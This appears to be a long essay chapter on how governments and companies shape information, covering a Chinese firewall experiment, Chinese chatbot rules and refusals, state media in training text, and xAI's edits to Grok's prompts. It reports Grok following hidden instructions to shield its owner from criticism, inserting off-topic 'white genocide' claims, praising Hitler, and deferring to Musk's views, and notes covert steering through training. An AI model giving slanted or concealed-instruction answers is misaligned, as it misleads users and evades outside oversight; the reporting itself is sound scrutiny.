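The Great Firewall, part of a project directed by the Ministry of Public Security, has blocked foreign websites since 2003. It is meant for publishers the Communist Party cannot command, since those inside China censor themselves or follow orders from the party's Propaganda Department. In the mid-2010s it blocked nine of the world's 20 most visited news sites, including the BBC and the *New York Times*. People could get around it with software that cost at most about $25 a month, but only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for it. The government shut off some of the cheaper services during the yearly meeting of the People's Congress but let them operate on most days.

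People may have stayed behind the firewall because they were afraid, because the software for getting round it was a nuisance, or because they had little interest in foreign news. To find out, Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment at two Beijing universities. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students without mentioning censorship. Of these, 331 already used such software. Chen and Yang randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups.

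| Free software for 18 months | Encouragement to read foreign news | Students |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 185 |
| No | Yes | 328 |
| Yes | No | 313 |
| Yes | Yes | 650 |

The software was one of the best products on the market, took less than a minute to set up, and recorded which foreign websites the students visited. For the first two months of encouragement, students received newsletters that described blocked websites and explained that foreign outlets often report sensitive events differently. For the next two months, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding the answer on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Students who got the encouragement without the software gave almost the same survey answers as those who got neither, so the newsletters and payments did not change opinions by themselves. The final survey, in April 2017, had 1,372 respondents,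 including some students who had used such software from the start.

Free access alone changed very little. Only 55 percent of the students who got the software without encouragement activated it, whereas 86 percent of those who won a free video subscription activated that within a week. Students who used the software regularly spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, roughly half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They spent almost no time on foreign news, and this did not change over the months.

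Fear does not seem to have been the main reason. The students knew the software logged their activity, yet 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women who took part used it to visit pornographic websites at least once. The newsletters had no visible effect on reading, but the quizzes did, and $2.50 is too little to make someone risk serious punishment. However, most of the students attended an elite and unusually liberal university, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated such software at the time. Other people might have been more afraid, or might be more afraid now.

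After the payments stopped, students who had received both the software and the encouragement kept reading the *New York Times*, spending 3.4 minutes a week more on it than students who had received only the software. That difference was about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes a week that the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States spent on its website. In the week the Panama Papers revealed the hidden wealth of politicians around the world, the students' reading time more than doubled. When the free subscription ran out, 23 percent paid to renew it.

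Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. More than 99 percent already knew about the censorship, but students disagreed widely about how much it hid. After reading foreign news, they raised their estimates of how heavily domestic outlets were censored. The experiment cannot rule out that some students just formed a habit of reading it. Still, it reveals a weakness in detectability as a safeguard, because people can know that a government censors the news without knowing that it hides anything they would care about.

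### How far students' views moved

The table compares students who had both free software and encouragement with students who had not been exposed to foreign news in this way.

| Outcome | Difference at the end of the study |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to seven questions about censored news | +0.9 |
| Trust in the central government (0 to 10) | −1.6 |
| Rating of the government's economic performance (0 to 10) | −1.3 |
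| Forecast of China's economic growth in 2017 | −0.9 percentage points |
| Plans to apply to a graduate school abroad | +13.5 percentage points, from 21.1 percent |

The students knew no more than others about events that Chinese media had covered, so they had not just started following the news more closely. They were also more likely to have heard of earlier protests, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. The survey included a question about a made-up "Tomorrow Revolution" to check for bluffing, and almost nobody claimed to have heard of it.

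Not all of the students' beliefs became more accurate. Their forecast for the Shanghai stock market turned out too low, and their forecast for American economic growth moved further from the true figure. The *New York Times* also selects what it reports, and Chen and Yang do not equate its readers' views with the truth. But the students now had a second source, which is what Mill's argument requires.

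Chen and Yang also ranked all the students on all outcomes combined. The median student with both software and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. The persuasion rate is the estimated share of students lacking a given view who came to hold it. Its median across all outcomes was about 45 percent, far above the 3 to 8 percent in DellaVigna and Kaplan's lower estimate for Fox News. The comparison is rough because the Fox News study measured votes rather than survey answers, but a contrary source would plausibly matter most to people who had never had one.

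The effect was largest among students who had started with a favourable view of the government and among those who knew least about censored events. It was also larger among students from poorer families and those whose parents were not party members. The students who had bought such software before the experiment came from richer and politically better-connected families. China's censorship therefore seems to have influenced people most when they had few other ways to learn what it hid. Prat similarly found that an American media owner has most power over people who follow few sources. Nazi radio was different, as its antisemitic broadcasts worked best where hatred of Jews was already strong.

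Students who lost trust in the government talked about politics with other students more often, and more of them planned to leave the country. They did not report taking part in more protests.

Little of what they learned reached anyone else. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure in a simple model of how knowledge spreads among students. In the model, giving the software to many more students barely weakens censorship, because most never read the foreign news and the few who do tell too few others. If every student also received the encouragement, enough would start reading for nearly all to become informed. The data cover only roommates, so they may miss conversations with other people. The model also assumes the government would not tighten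 its controls in response.

This kind of censorship depends on people not being curious enough to look for censored facts, so a chatbot could undermine it by showing them those facts unprompted. The students who wanted only Google and YouTube could ignore the *New York Times*, but a student who asked an uncensored chatbot to explain the 1980s for a history essay might read about the killings around Tiananmen Square in the answer. A government that relies on such censorship therefore has good reason to control what chatbots tell people.

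### What Chinese law requires of chatbots

China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The rules cover services offered to the public in China but exempt research and products that the public there cannot use.

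Providers must uphold "core socialist values". Their models must not produce pornography or content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, promotes ethnic hatred, endangers national security or damages the country's image. The law treats a provider as the producer of its chatbot's answers and holds it responsible for them. A provider that finds an illegal answer must stop the model from giving it, retrain the model where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm.

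The regulator's first draft, from April 2023, would have required everything a model wrote to be true and accurate. The final version requires providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The political limits remained outright prohibitions, so a company faces a clearer legal risk if its chatbot criticises the party than if it gets a date wrong.

A technical document from February 2024 set numerical thresholds for these duties, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 built on it. Under the 2024 document, a company checks a sample of each source of training text and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. The company also prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that the model should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than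 5 percent of those it should answer.

The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company cannot comply by making its chatbot silent on politics. It has to shape the chatbot's answers to make them acceptable, as well as block some of them. An omission in a fluent answer is much harder to detect than a refusal.

Later rules have added to these duties. Since September 2025, companies have had to label text, images and other content that AI generates, though the labels do not show what the AI had to leave out. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added provisions on AI research, ethics and risk monitoring. In December 2025 the regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, including a requirement to train them on data that fits core socialist values.

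Democratic governments also pressure AI companies over political content, but Chinese companies need the regulator's approval before they can offer a chatbot to the public. Under the five tests, this is accountability in the wrong direction, because companies answer to the state for what their chatbots tell people, and the people cannot hold the state to account through elections.

### What Chinese chatbots refuse to answer

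In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models answered, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

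One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody, as a Japanese scientist. Its developers may have wanted to mislead people who asked about Liu. Or they may have removed so much text about him from the training data that the model made something up, as models often do. A user cannot tell which happened, and would form the same false belief either way.

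The Chinese models also refused questions in English more often than the foreign ones did, so Chinese-language training text alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The developers' choices probably matter too. A comparison between countries cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals, but regulation is the most likely cause because Chinese law describes in detail the behaviour that Pan and Xu found.

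China has less control over these models once they leave the country. Waight and colleagues recall that when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its answers attracted attention worldwide for matching the Chinese government's political preferences. But DeepSeek had let anyone download and modify the model, and within weeks the American company Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to answer the forbidden questions. People outside China who know about this version can use it to avoid the restrictions, though they then depend on Perplexity's choices. People in China who use the official service cannot switch so easily.

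### The data plan for 2028

China's national data plan, which runs to 2028, aims to supply industry with data for training AI. The National Data Administration, a government agency, published it on 8 June 2026. Jiang (2026), in *The world faces an AI data crunch*, reports that it calls for tested collections of training data in fields such as manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, finance and healthcare, and in newer ones such as self-driving cars and robots. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes six initiatives to supply, label and use "high-quality industrial datasets". In August 2026, Trabelsi (2026), in *עד 2028* ("By 2028"), an article in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, described a Chinese plan with the same end date to take over the answers that chatbots give. The aims of the national data plan do not amount to a plan to steer political answers.

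The plan could still have political effects later. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of the content on the world's websites, according to figures in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). The companies behind WeChat and Douyin, two of China's largest platforms, do not share their data with outside developers. When text is this scarce, whoever supplies it has more influence over what models learn. A state that organises the supply of data about factories and hospitals could use the same arrangements for history or news, though the plan does not set this out.

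A general collection of Chinese text would have more effect on chatbots' political answers. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) discusses version 4.0 of one such collection, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, announced in September 2026. Cowhig, who translates Chinese documents, suspects that its compilers filter out politically unwelcome text but offers no evidence. The compilers do have a reason to filter, because companies must reject sources with too much illegal content.

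### State-written text in American models

The Chinese government does not regulate OpenAI or Anthropic. It blocks many foreign websites to keep people in China from reading them, but its own articles are free for anyone to copy, including companies that collect training text. In six studies, Waight and colleagues traced these articles from Chinese newspapers to the answers of American chatbots.

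The researchers began with two sets of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. In the first study, they looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training LLMs, with almost 190 million documents in Chinese. They counted two documents as a match if the documents shared enough five-word sequences that one had probably copied from the other, or both from a third.

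About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents about politics, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on which leader or institution they mentioned. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from websites the researchers could identify as government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a company that excluded those sites from its training text would still take in most of this material. The share of state-influenced text is probably larger than 1.64 percent, because the two sets contain only some of what the Chinese state writes or orders.

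Companies keep their training text secret, so the second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on the articles. The researchers picked 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Guessing ten words in a row would be very hard, so the training text almost certainly included these phrases, though this does not show that they affected the opinions the models express.

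#### Testing for cause and effect

The third study, the Llama 2 experiment that included the question "Is China an autocracy?", did test for an effect. The researchers matched the ordinary state-media articles to the scripted ones by subject and date. On 144 questions about China, they compared each retrained version's answers with the original model's.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer in Chinese that was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the articles had made no difference. Ordinary state-media articles and random web text had the same effect, but a smaller one. The ordinary state-media articles covered the same events, so choice of subject alone cannot explain the larger effect of the scripted ones.

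This is the one clearly causal result among the six studies, because the researchers chose which text each version of the model received. It applies directly only to small models that anyone can modify. Llama 2 had learned from relatively little Chinese text, and the new articles came late in its training, so each article probably affected it more than it would a large commercial model. The researchers got the same result with Llama 3.1, but acknowledge they do not know how closely their method resembles what companies do.

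The effect also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and weaker in languages with different writing systems. People in Taiwan write in traditional characters and have a free press, so a model trained on articles scripted by Beijing could give them answers that few Taiwanese newspapers would print.

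The fourth study tested commercial models. If state-coordinated media had influenced them, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers into one language and removed anything that showed the original language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time, so the model was not just more positive about everything in Chinese.

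The researchers then used an LLM as the judge, which let them test more models and questions. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China.

| Model | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's larger model showed the bigger difference, so making models more capable did not remove it. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese, but showed no clear difference for Britain or the United States. The fifth study repeated the test with questions people had asked on ChatGPT and two Chinese question-and-answer websites, and found the same pattern.

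Changing the language changed the answers, but the fourth and fifth studies cannot show that state media was the reason. People who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write in English, even when nobody has told them what to write. Waight and colleagues accept that each result could have another explanation, but they argue that state influence on the training text explains all six together better than any alternative they know of. Censorship makes writers' own views harder to separate from state influence, because a model trained on the Chinese web learns from what the censors left there.

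These studies measured the chatbots' answers but did not test whether those answers changed anyone's mind. The persuasion experiments suggest that they might, but the chatbots in those experiments were trying to persuade. A favourable tone in a short reply to a factual question would probably have less effect on any one reader, though it could reach many more people.

#### The pattern in 37 countries

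The sixth study tested whether this happens outside China. It covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language, so its own media probably supplies much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked GPT and Claude models a total of 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, in the local language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with a free press, such as Norway, the two were similar or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

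The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, and when they used other measures of press freedom. But it is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer and to have less text online, either of which could also affect a model. The studies of China make state media a plausible cause in these 37 countries too, but Waight and colleagues did not trace scripted articles through the training text in those countries' languages as they did for Chinese.

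The models in the original tests are now old, but Waight and colleagues repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication, and their website lets readers explore the results. A company could remove the difference between languages, for example by having its chatbot translate every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove only the visible symptom. Any state-written text would remain in the training data, and researchers would lose the comparison that allowed them to detect its influence.

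#### Influence without a plan

Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. The Chinese government wrote its articles for Chinese newspaper readers, often before chatbots existed, and the AI companies copied whatever they could find. Neither set out to change how an American chatbot describes the Communist Party. The influence fits the definition of automated control in one respect, because no person chose the effect in detail, even though a government chose the words.

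Competition offers little protection against this kind of influence. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and neither has an obvious reason to flatter Xi Jinping, but models from both gave more favorable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese. Someone who checked one against the other would find similar answers and might take this as confirmation. A chatbot can also repeat phrases from the *People's Daily* in its own neutral tone, so its users may not realize where the phrases came from, as the newspaper's readers would.

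Institutions with better intentions, such as health ministries, can influence models in the same way. In a smaller test using official vaccination schedules, which differ between countries, Waight and colleagues found strong signs that public health agencies influence what models say about them. They expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a great deal, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language that has little other text online and few speakers abroad.

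Now that the effect is public, governments have a reason to seek it. Authoritarian governments have an advantage, because they can make many outlets repeat the same phrases and can delete whatever contradicts them. They also fund state media, so its articles can stay free to read. Independent newspapers need income from readers, and many have put their articles behind paywalls or, like the *New York Times*, gone to court to stop AI companies from using them without payment. The newspapers have good reasons to do this, but each one that succeeds leaves state media with a larger share of the text that models learn from.

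## Grok and the power of a company over its chatbot's answers

Elon Musk controls both the social network X and the company that makes Grok, a chatbot that X users can bring into any public discussion by tagging its account. In 2025, three changes to Grok's system prompt altered its answers on subjects Musk had strong views about. Outsiders noticed all three quickly. The company reversed the first two, but soon brought back part of the third.

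### Three changes in 2025

xAI, Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 in February 2025 and advertised it as "maximally truth-seeking". A user asked it to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to share its instructions. Grok called Musk "a notable contender", Euronews (2025) reported, but also revealed an instruction to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI let users see Grok's prompt, and several of them posted about the line on X.

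Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an xAI employee who used to work at OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone, and that Musk had no part in it. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he also said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. When Euronews checked in early March, Grok again readily named Musk. But in tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way, but nobody outside the company could confirm this.

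The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For several hours, Grok answered questions on topics such as a baseball player's salary and the renaming of HBO Max with remarks about "white genocide", a conspiracy theory that white South Africans are the target of an extermination campaign. This change was easy to notice because the replies were public and had nothing to do with the questions. Someone later deleted many of them. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not name the person responsible. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often posted similar claims. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish future ones, require a review of every edit and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

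Before the third change, Musk publicly accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Grok had told a user in June that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI also added an instruction to assume that subjective views from the media were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Anyone could read both instructions, because xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May.

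On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took the chatbot off X and apologised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had accidentally restored some old instructions. One of these told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison noticed that this line was not in the history of xAI's published prompts, so people who relied on those prompts had not seen all of Grok's instructions.

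On 10 July, Musk objected to another of Grok's answers, which named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and said he would "fix that by morning". The next day, Grok named low fertility rates instead, one of Musk's own concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

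Also in July, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI explained that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what Musk or the company had said. To stop this, xAI added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on Musk's stated beliefs (Willison, 2025). In tests by AFP, Grok consulted Musk's posts before choosing a side in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, but most of its answers did not mention him. If xAI's explanation is right, Musk's influence on these answers came from the model's own reasoning and not from a decision by the company.

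### The New York Times test

The *New York Times* measured how far these edits shifted Grok's answers by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different prompts that xAI had used over the previous months. In one example described by The Decoder, Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. It declined to choose under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

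FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the *Times* as reporting that, by 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A business version that ran without the X prompt gave answers closer to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Because the reporters recreated the older versions by swapping prompts, the prompts probably caused most of the differences. This method could not have detected any slant that xAI put into the model through training.

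These results show that a prompt can change a chatbot's answers a lot, but not very precisely. Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes a post in which Musk blamed the training text, complaining that the internet contains a huge amount of left-wing rubbish and much less right-wing rubbish. An owner who believes this has a reason to change the training as well as the prompt.

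### Why a prompt is faster than a newsroom

Murdoch and Berlusconi needed editors, presenters and reporters to carry out their wishes. Journalists who disagree with an owner can argue, resign or tell a rival newspaper, and replacing them costs money and takes months. A chatbot's owner needs only one person with access to the system prompt. That person can add a sentence that applies to every later conversation, which costs almost nothing and requires no further training of the model. Few others in the company need to know.

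The same speed makes mistakes likely. A newspaper editor would have noticed a paragraph about South Africa in an article on baseball salaries, but nobody read Grok's replies before they went out. In May and July, a few lines written for one purpose changed answers to all kinds of questions.

Crude edits like this are fairly easy to catch. The instruction is ordinary text, and users can sometimes get the chatbot to repeat it, though chatbots also output instructions they were never given. Many answers change at the same time, so people can compare screenshots from before and after. Outsiders who obtain the old prompts can rerun them, as the *Times* did.

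Training a model to answer differently leaves no written instruction for users to find. The changes come in a new version of the model, mixed with many others, and can be limited to one subject. Developers can also alter a model's internal workings directly. In 2024, Anthropic located the parts of its model Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. When asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic announced the experiment, and its effect was obvious. If a company secretly made a model's associations with a politician slightly more favourable, the change would be much harder to detect.

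The three incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often companies steer their chatbots, because people hear mainly about clumsy attempts.

### Grokipedia's sources

Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he accused of spreading legacy-media propaganda. He said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", according to PolitiFact.

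*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the whole site, with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles. The two Cornell Tech researchers downloaded the Grokipedia articles within three days of the site's launch. About 56 percent carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these were very similar to the originals, averaging 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical. Articles without the notice averaged 0.77.

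To compare sources, the researchers used a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate websites they have often argued about.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for Grokipedia articles without the notice and their Wikipedia counterparts | 0.9% | 11.7% |

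Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia's articles are longer and contain about twice as many citations, which explains part of the gap. Wikipedia is also likely to do well when judged by a list its own editors wrote, and Triedman works part-time for a company linked to Wikipedia, though this study was not part of that job. But ratings by outside experts gave a similar result. By those ratings, only 0.03 percent of Grokipedia's citations went to the least credible websites, but that was three times Wikipedia's share.

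The changes were concentrated in politics. Of the 2,056 articles the researchers examined on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93 percent lacked the notice and nearly 22 percent cited a blacklisted source. Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States opens with the history of partisan newspapers, while Grokipedia's opens by describing a left-liberal slant in the mainstream media as "empirically observed". Triedman and Mantzarlis read too few articles closely to measure political slant across the site. A later study by two Dublin universities compared nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages with Grokipedia's versions. A substantial subset differed markedly in sourcing and political leaning, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Study on Grokipedia’s right leaning news sources*.

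Some changes were improvements. Grokipedia's article on the Canadian actress Ellen David, for example, was easier to read than Wikipedia's. But while Grokipedia had a public log of Grok's edits to articles it adapted from Wikipedia, the articles that differed most from Wikipedia had no log, so readers had little means of checking the most important changes.

Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that some articles cited Grok itself, with 1,050 links to X users' conversations with the chatbot. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, included a claim from a conversation in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Other AI companies could collect Grokipedia's articles as training text, much as they collected Chinese state media. Musk's influence might then reach people who never use Grok.

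### Companies' rules and their own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their chatbots should handle politics. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to be objective by default, to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, and not to pursue an agenda of their own. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also asks for balance. It adds that Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions, should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and should prefer neutral words to loaded ones. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults. Under both documents, the company decides which questions count as disputed, and that decision can be political.

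Both companies report good results from their own tests. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses showed detectable political bias, as Miller reported. But that figure comes from real traffic, most of which isn't about politics, so it would be low even if ChatGPT slanted many of its political answers. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that gave models pairs of matching requests from opposite political sides and measured whether they helped both sides equally. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent, Grok 4 scored 96 percent and GPT-5 scored 89 percent. A model can pass such a test and still favour one side when a user asks a neutral question.

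### Outside tests of political bias

Outside tests have been less favorable. In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six models political questions and recorded how often each gave only left-leaning arguments, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
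| Arya (Gab, a right-wing social network) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Arya, which Gab had built on "conservative principles", still gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-leaning answers more often. On transgender rights, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, which matched Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on that subject.

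An essay on LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, argues that the *Post*'s method is unsound, partly because some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific evidence, so a model that reports the evidence accurately counts as biased. The political centre also differs between countries. For the Swedish election of 2026, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology had six models write more than 148,000 texts on 107 issues. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that five of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed on migration, crime and gender. The study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), adds that the models generally followed explicit instructions to argue for or against a proposal, so their leanings were defaults that a user could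 override.

People's impressions of the models do not always match the politics of the models' owners either. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and a co-author asked Americans to judge models released by late summer 2025. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that respondents considered Grok the most left-wing. This is hard to reconcile with the *Times* result, unless the survey used Grok without its X prompt.

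#### Forced choices in the 2026 midterms

In an October 2026 test, the two companies' models favored opposite parties. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 three times whom to vote for in each of 479 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when the models chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time. Out of 1,437 requests each, GPT refused to answer 313 and Grok refused 375. Local opinion does not explain the choices, since GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

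Much of Grok's leaning may have come from its searches. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and posts from X in 41 percent. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of searching. The researchers also noticed extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

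OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the version for software developers and had demanded a recommendation, while the ordinary ChatGPT app refused to answer the same question. The Grok app also refused. Parikh replied that simple tricks got both apps to answer, with largely similar results, and that the same leanings could show up in answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports both views. The test is therefore better evidence of what the models recommend when made to choose than of what they tell most voters.

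### What could enforce the rules

Companies write these rules and can rewrite them. In February and May 2025, fear of embarrassment quickly led xAI to reverse changes that few people would defend. It had less effect in July, when xAI withdrew the antisemitic answers but kept the aim of making Grok politically incorrect. Public pressure also depends on whom people blame. *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance warned in December 2026 that people who build AI, with the possible exception of Musk, will push their own politics.

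Reputation also works only if outsiders can see what a company does. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. Even a complete prompt would not show what happened in training.

Competition lets users switch chatbots, and Google's Gemini shows that a popular one can present both sides. But some customers may want a chatbot that agrees with them, as many Fox News viewers wanted a channel that did, and xAI has marketed Grok as the "non-woke" choice. More hopefully, *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans of both parties did not seem to want AI that kept them in an echo chamber. But people often say the same about news, so the AI they use would be better evidence than their survey answers.

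Employees could refuse to write a slanted instruction or tell the press about it. But xAI blamed an employee for the February change and an unauthorised edit for the one in May. The review xAI then promised makes it harder for one engineer to act alone but doesn't restrain an owner who can approve the edit.

Authorities in Turkey, Poland and California have acted against Grok, but none of these cases was about whether an owner may tilt a chatbot's political answers. In July 2025, Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation after Grok insulted President Erdoğan, and a court restricted access to some of its content, eWeek reported. Poland complained to the European Commission about offensive remarks on its politicians. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexualised images of women and children, according to sources that Common Sense Media (2026)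 lists. A law against tilting a chatbot's political answers would need someone to decide what a balanced answer is. If that were a government official, the government would gain part of the control that the owner lost.

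## The US government's pressure on AI companies and platforms

The US government does not own the social networks or chatbots that most Americans use, but officials of both parties have tried to influence what people find there. In 2021, officials privately urged platforms to act against posts about COVID-19, and since 2025 the government has used federal contracts to influence AI models. When a company gives in, corporate and state control combine, because the company carries out the government's aim. Users see only the company's decision and may not know that the government had any part in it.

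### Requests to remove posts

In early 2021, as COVID-19 vaccines became widely available, White House staff began pressing Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to act against posts that discouraged vaccination. They demanded data and rule changes, and accused Facebook of hiding the size of the problem. In July, President Joe Biden said that platforms were "killing people". Days later, his communications director said the administration was reviewing the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over their users' posts. In August, Facebook announced that it had removed dozens of pages, groups and accounts linked to 12 people whom officials had blamed for much of the misinformation.

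The contacts over elections were calmer and began under Donald Trump's first administration. Before the 2020 election, FBI agents met regularly with the platforms and warned them about foreign influence operations. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, forwarded reports from local election officials about posts that gave, for example, the wrong voting date. It noted that it would not reward or punish a company for how it handled them.

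The lawsuits that followed covered whose posts the platforms had restricted and why, but not whether the restrictions changed anyone's beliefs about vaccines or elections.

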